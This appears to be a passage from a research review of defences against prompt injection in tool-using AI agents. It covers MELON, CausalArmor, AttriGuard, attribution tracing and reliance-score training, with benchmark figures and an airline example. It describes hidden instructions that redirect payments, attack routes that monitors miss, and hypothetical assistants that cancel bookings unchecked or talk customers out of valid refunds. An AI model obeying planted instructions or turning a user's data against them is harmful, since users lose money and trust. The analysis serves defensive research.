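The closest evidence on oversight comes from agents, which are models that use software tools to do tasks such as reading email or sending money. Most of it concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in a document or web page the agent will read. Suppose a customer asks the airline's assistant to summarise a complaint, and the attachment contains hidden instructions to pay a refund into a stranger's account. If the assistant obeys, the payment relies heavily on the attachment and hardly at all on the customer's request. The warning sign is therefore high reliance on a source that is not authorised to give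 instructions.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, look for actions that don't depend on what the user asked. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent reads the user's request and the tool results, and proposes an action.
2. The same model reads the tool results again, but with the user's request masked. In its place is a neutral prompt that asks for a summary and tells the model to carry out any instructions in the text.
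3. MELON compares the proposed action with every action from the masked runs so far, and stops the agent if two are similar enough.

A request for a summary shouldn't lead to a payment unless the text contains an instruction to pay. MELON keeps the actions from earlier masked runs because a masked run has no user task to do first and may follow a hidden instruction several steps before the real run does.

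Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work with 97 harmless tasks and 629 attack cases. With GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate across four kinds of attack from 16.06% to 0.24%. But it also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 80.41% to 68.04%.

MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 harmless tasks, or 9.28%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to security risks and are not errors. Their argument is reasonable as a warning, but the users did ask for those actions. If one task in 1,000 contained an attack, this false-alarm rate would produce about 927 false alarms in 10,000 tasks, and at most ten correct alarms.

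MELON also can't detect attacks that work through the agent's words, such as persuading the user to make an expensive purchase, because it compares only tool calls. These made up 73% of the 66 attacks it missed across three models. Comparing the agent's whole output instead worked much worse, because the wording differed between runs even when the action was the same. In one test, this change raised the attack success rate from 0.95% to 17.33%.

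Zhu and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee for a version with many neutral prompts. If n prompts give similarity scores between 0 and 1, and the expected score for a harmless action is μ, then

P(average score > θ) ≤ exp( −2n(θ − μ)² )

where θ is the alarm threshold. With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and 100 prompts, the limit on false alarms is about 0.03%. But the formula assumes that the runs make independent errors. If the user asks the agent to work through a to-do list, nearly all 100 masked runs might follow the same list, and averaging them would not remove the false alarm.

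### Comparing the request with the documents

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use leave-one-out scores instead. When an agent proposes an action that could do harm, such as sending money, they score the user's request and each tool result separately, and divide each score by the number of tokens in the agent's output. At the default setting, CausalArmor flags any tool result that scores higher than the request. These are invented scores for three payments by the airline's assistant:

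| Payment | Score of the request | Score of the tool result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to a card number that the customer typed | 1.5 | 0.3 | Allowed |
| Payment demanded by hidden text | 0.1 | 2.0 | Flagged |
| Refund to a card number found in the booking record | 0.7 | 1.1 | Flagged |

When CausalArmor flags an action, a second model removes instructions from the flagged text, the software deletes the agent's later reasoning, and the agent chooses again. A smaller model computes the scores instead of the agent's own model.

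Kim and colleagues also derive a limit on the chance that an attack succeeds:

P(success) ≤ T · M · exp( −(β + γ) )

T is the number of steps and M the number of harmful actions available. β is how strongly the agent prefers the authorised action once the suspicious text is removed, and γ is the further advantage from cleaning the text, both in nats. With 10 steps, 5 harmful actions and a combined advantage (β + γ) of 5 nats, the limit is 34%, which isn't very reassuring. At 10 nats it is 0.2%. The limit assumes that cleaning works at every step, so it can't be used to show that the cleaning model is good enough.

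*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) aims to weaken a text's commands while keeping its facts. A model rewrites each tool result so that, for example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text calls for sending one. The agent then repeats the step with the rewritten text. If it chooses the same action again, the original action goes ahead. If it calls the same tool with different details, another model judges whether the action fits the user's request.

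The table gives results on AgentDojo, averaged over the attacks in each paper.

| Defence and agent model | Successful attacks, before → after | Harmless tasks completed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80.4% → 68.0% |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% → 0.5% | 53.6% → 56.3% |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% |
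| AttriGuard, Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5% → 0% | 59.8% → 54.4% |

This is good evidence that comparing sources can stop known attacks. The effect on harmless work is less certain, since each test had fewer than 100 harmless tasks. The ten-point gain with AttriGuard amounts to nine tasks, and may partly come from an added instruction to make independent tool calls together. CausalArmor's loss with Gemini 3 Pro is six tasks. If that loss is real and one task in 1,000 contains an attack, using CausalArmor on 10,000 tasks would prevent less than one successful attack and result in about 620 fewer completed tasks. That could still be worthwhile for an agent that can empty a bank account.

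Results for the same defence also differ between studies. With Llama-3.3-70B, 1.27% of attacks succeeded against MELON in tests by Zhu and colleagues, compared with 10.46% in a study by He and colleagues that used a partly different set of attacks. The second study also left out attacks that work through text alone and tasks in which the user lets outside text decide the action, which are the cases MELON handled worst. All these figures are for fixed attacks, and monitors generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

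### Influence is not permission

The third payment in the airline example is legitimate because the customer chose the refund and the assistant only looked up the card number. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested how a score like CausalArmor's responds to such cases. They wrote 24 pairs of cases in which the user authorised the same action, but a necessary detail, such as an account number, came from the user in one version and from a legitimate tool in the other.

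In all 24 pairs, the action looked more like an attack when the tool supplied the detail. The score shifted by an average of 1.18 with Llama as the scoring model and 1.01 with Gemma. Changing the action to an unauthorised one, such as paying a different person, shifted the score by only 0.53 and 0.46, so the score responded less to attacks than to a harmless change in where the information came from.

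No threshold separated authorised from unauthorised actions well. When Ahad and colleagues set the threshold high enough to avoid all false alarms, the Llama scores flagged 12 of 48 unauthorised actions and the Gemma scores flagged 18. At CausalArmor's default threshold, the Llama scores flagged 36 of 48 unauthorised actions, but also 30 of 48 authorised ones.

The researchers designed these pairs to isolate the problem, so the rates don't apply to agents in general. They also had to reconstruct the score from the CausalArmor paper because the code was unavailable. But they found a similar pattern in 29 actions from ordinary benchmark tasks. The user's request outweighed the tool results in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the necessary detail, and in 17% of cases where the agent had to look it up, which is a large part of what agents are used for.

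CausalArmor's fairly good record on harmless tasks is compatible with this, because the agent can retry a flagged action after the cleaning. If the card number survives the cleaning, the false alarm only causes a delay. A monitor that sent every flag to an employee would not have this advantage. It would need a separate rule about what each source may be used for, for instance that a booking record may supply a card number but may not determine who receives the money.

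### What happens after an alarm

Ahad and colleagues also tested AttriGuard on authorised and unauthorised versions of the same actions, with 240 attempts at each. It blocked 47% of the authorised actions and 36% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The model that judges doubtful cases was stricter with the unauthorised actions that reached it. But 57.5% of the unauthorised actions passed without reaching it because they matched the repeated run exactly, compared with 29.2% of the authorised ones.

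AttriGuard did better when the researchers let agents continue to the end of 14 tasks. When the documents contained text that conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised result occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. The authorised result occurred in 38 runs without it and 47 with it, though this increase could be due to chance.

AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine authorised actions, and the agent recovered in none of those runs. Counting correct and false alarms would therefore not be enough to predict how many users got the right result, because that also depended heavily on what the agent did after a block.

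The software around a monitor can also fail. In the version Ahad and colleagues tested, some blocks caused AttriGuard to skip its check on the agent's next set of actions. As a result, 18 of 168 sensitive actions ran unchecked, and two of those 18 produced the unauthorised result.

### Tracing planted text

When someone already knows that an output is bad, context attribution can help find the cause. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two kinds of prompt injection, and it ranked the planted text as the most influential part of the context in more than 95% of cases.

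For long contexts, *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) narrows the search in stages. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it starts with eight groups of 25. It scores each group, keeps the best five, splits each in half and scores the halves, repeating until five single passages remain. The scores combine several methods, including leave-one-out and an approximation of Shapley values.

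In one test, Wang and colleagues planted five false passages for each question in a large collection of documents, and the system retrieved 50 passages to answer from. TracLLM found 89% of the planted passages. Leave-one-out scores alone found only 24%, because the false passages repeated one another.

Removing the passages that TracLLM identified also repaired most answers. With three planted passages per question, the model gave the false answer 50% of the time before the removal and 7% afterwards, compared with 5% without any planted passages. An airline could use such a trace to find a planted page, delete it and check which other conversations it had affected.

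However, this investigates outputs after the fact rather than monitoring them. TracLLM returns the five most influential passages for any output, including a good one, so its result can't flag a bad one. When Wang and colleagues planted a single instruction, only about a quarter of the returned passages contained any of it. Each trace also took about 1.5 to 11 minutes, and Wang and colleagues recommend the method for uses where delay is not the main concern.

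### Training a model on the score

A company that monitors reliance might also want to train its model to score well. The score could then rise without the answers improving, which would make it less useful as a warning.

*SelfCite* trains an 8-billion-parameter model to cite its sources, rewarding citations based on how the probability of the model's statement changes when parts of the context are removed. Because the reward is for choosing citations, the most direct way to earn it is to cite the sentences that influenced the statement, as the researchers intend. The reward should therefore stay fairly informative, although, like other removal scores, it is less reliable when the model misreads a sentence or already knows the fact.

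Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, reward a simpler sign of reliance, which is copying. They measure it in two ways:

coverage = total length of copied fragments / length of answer

density = sum of the squared lengths of copied fragments / length of answer

If a ten-token answer contains copied fragments of four and two tokens, its coverage is 0.6 and its density is 2.0. Density squares the fragment lengths, so long fragments count for more than scattered words. Long and colleagues noticed that, among six models in RAGTruth, those that copied more tended to produce fewer unfaithful passages. They therefore generated answers with a lot of copying, filtered them for quality, and trained a model called CopyPasteLLM to prefer those answers.

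The training worked well for its purpose. On FaithEval, a test whose passages contain false statements, a Llama-3-8B version of CopyPasteLLM gave the answer in the passage 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best alternative. The training required only 365 examples.

Training a model to copy also makes copying a weaker warning signal, because the model will copy whether or not it has found the right sentence. If it answers a question about refunds by repeating the baggage rule word for word, its coverage is 1.0. An answer that copies a misprinted drug dose from the source would score just as well. The link between copying and faithfulness in RAGTruth came from models that were not trained on this measure, so it may not hold for models that were.

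Training could also change the score, which is the difference in an answer's log probability with and without the document. Long and colleagues report that CopyPasteLLM differs from the original model mainly in how it relies on its own knowledge, and less in how it relies on the context. Suppose an answer has probability 0.90 with the document, and training reduces its probability without the document from 0.60 to 0.06. The score rises from 0.4 to 2.7 nats, although the model is no better at reading the document. An alarm threshold set before training would then be wrong, as it can be after a change in wording.

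Measuring a score's AUROC on the same kinds of error before and after this kind of training would test whether the score still detects them. Benchmarks such as FaithEval can't show this, because they measure how often answers follow the documents. Until the score has been tested this way, it would be sensible for a company to leave at least one reliance test out of its training. One such test is to replace a fact in the document and ask the question again.

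### Using the input against the user

Reliance scores can show where the content of an action came from, but not whether the action serves the user, because a model can rely fully on its input and still act against the user's interests. Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant to find a cheaper flight, and it cancels the existing booking before checking that the cheaper flight has seats. The cancellation depends on both the request and the booking record. MELON would probably allow it, because nothing in the masked run would prompt a cancellation.

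The operator's instructions can cause a similar problem. If the airline told its assistant to discourage refund claims, the assistant could study the policy and the customer's file closely, then use both to talk the customer out of a valid claim. Its input reliance would be high throughout.

Developers' accounts of their own monitoring focus more on behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access after limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests and added monitoring of trajectories, the sequences of steps that an agent takes. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), also from OpenAI, describes using reasoning models to look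 for signs of misbehaviour in how users respond in real conversations.

Neither summary mentions a reliance score. The agent defences described here have results only from simulated tasks, so their false-alarm rates in ordinary use are unknown. Users' replies can also reveal failures that reliance scores would miss. For example, a customer might reply that they wanted to change a flight, not cancel it, but by then the assistant has already acted.
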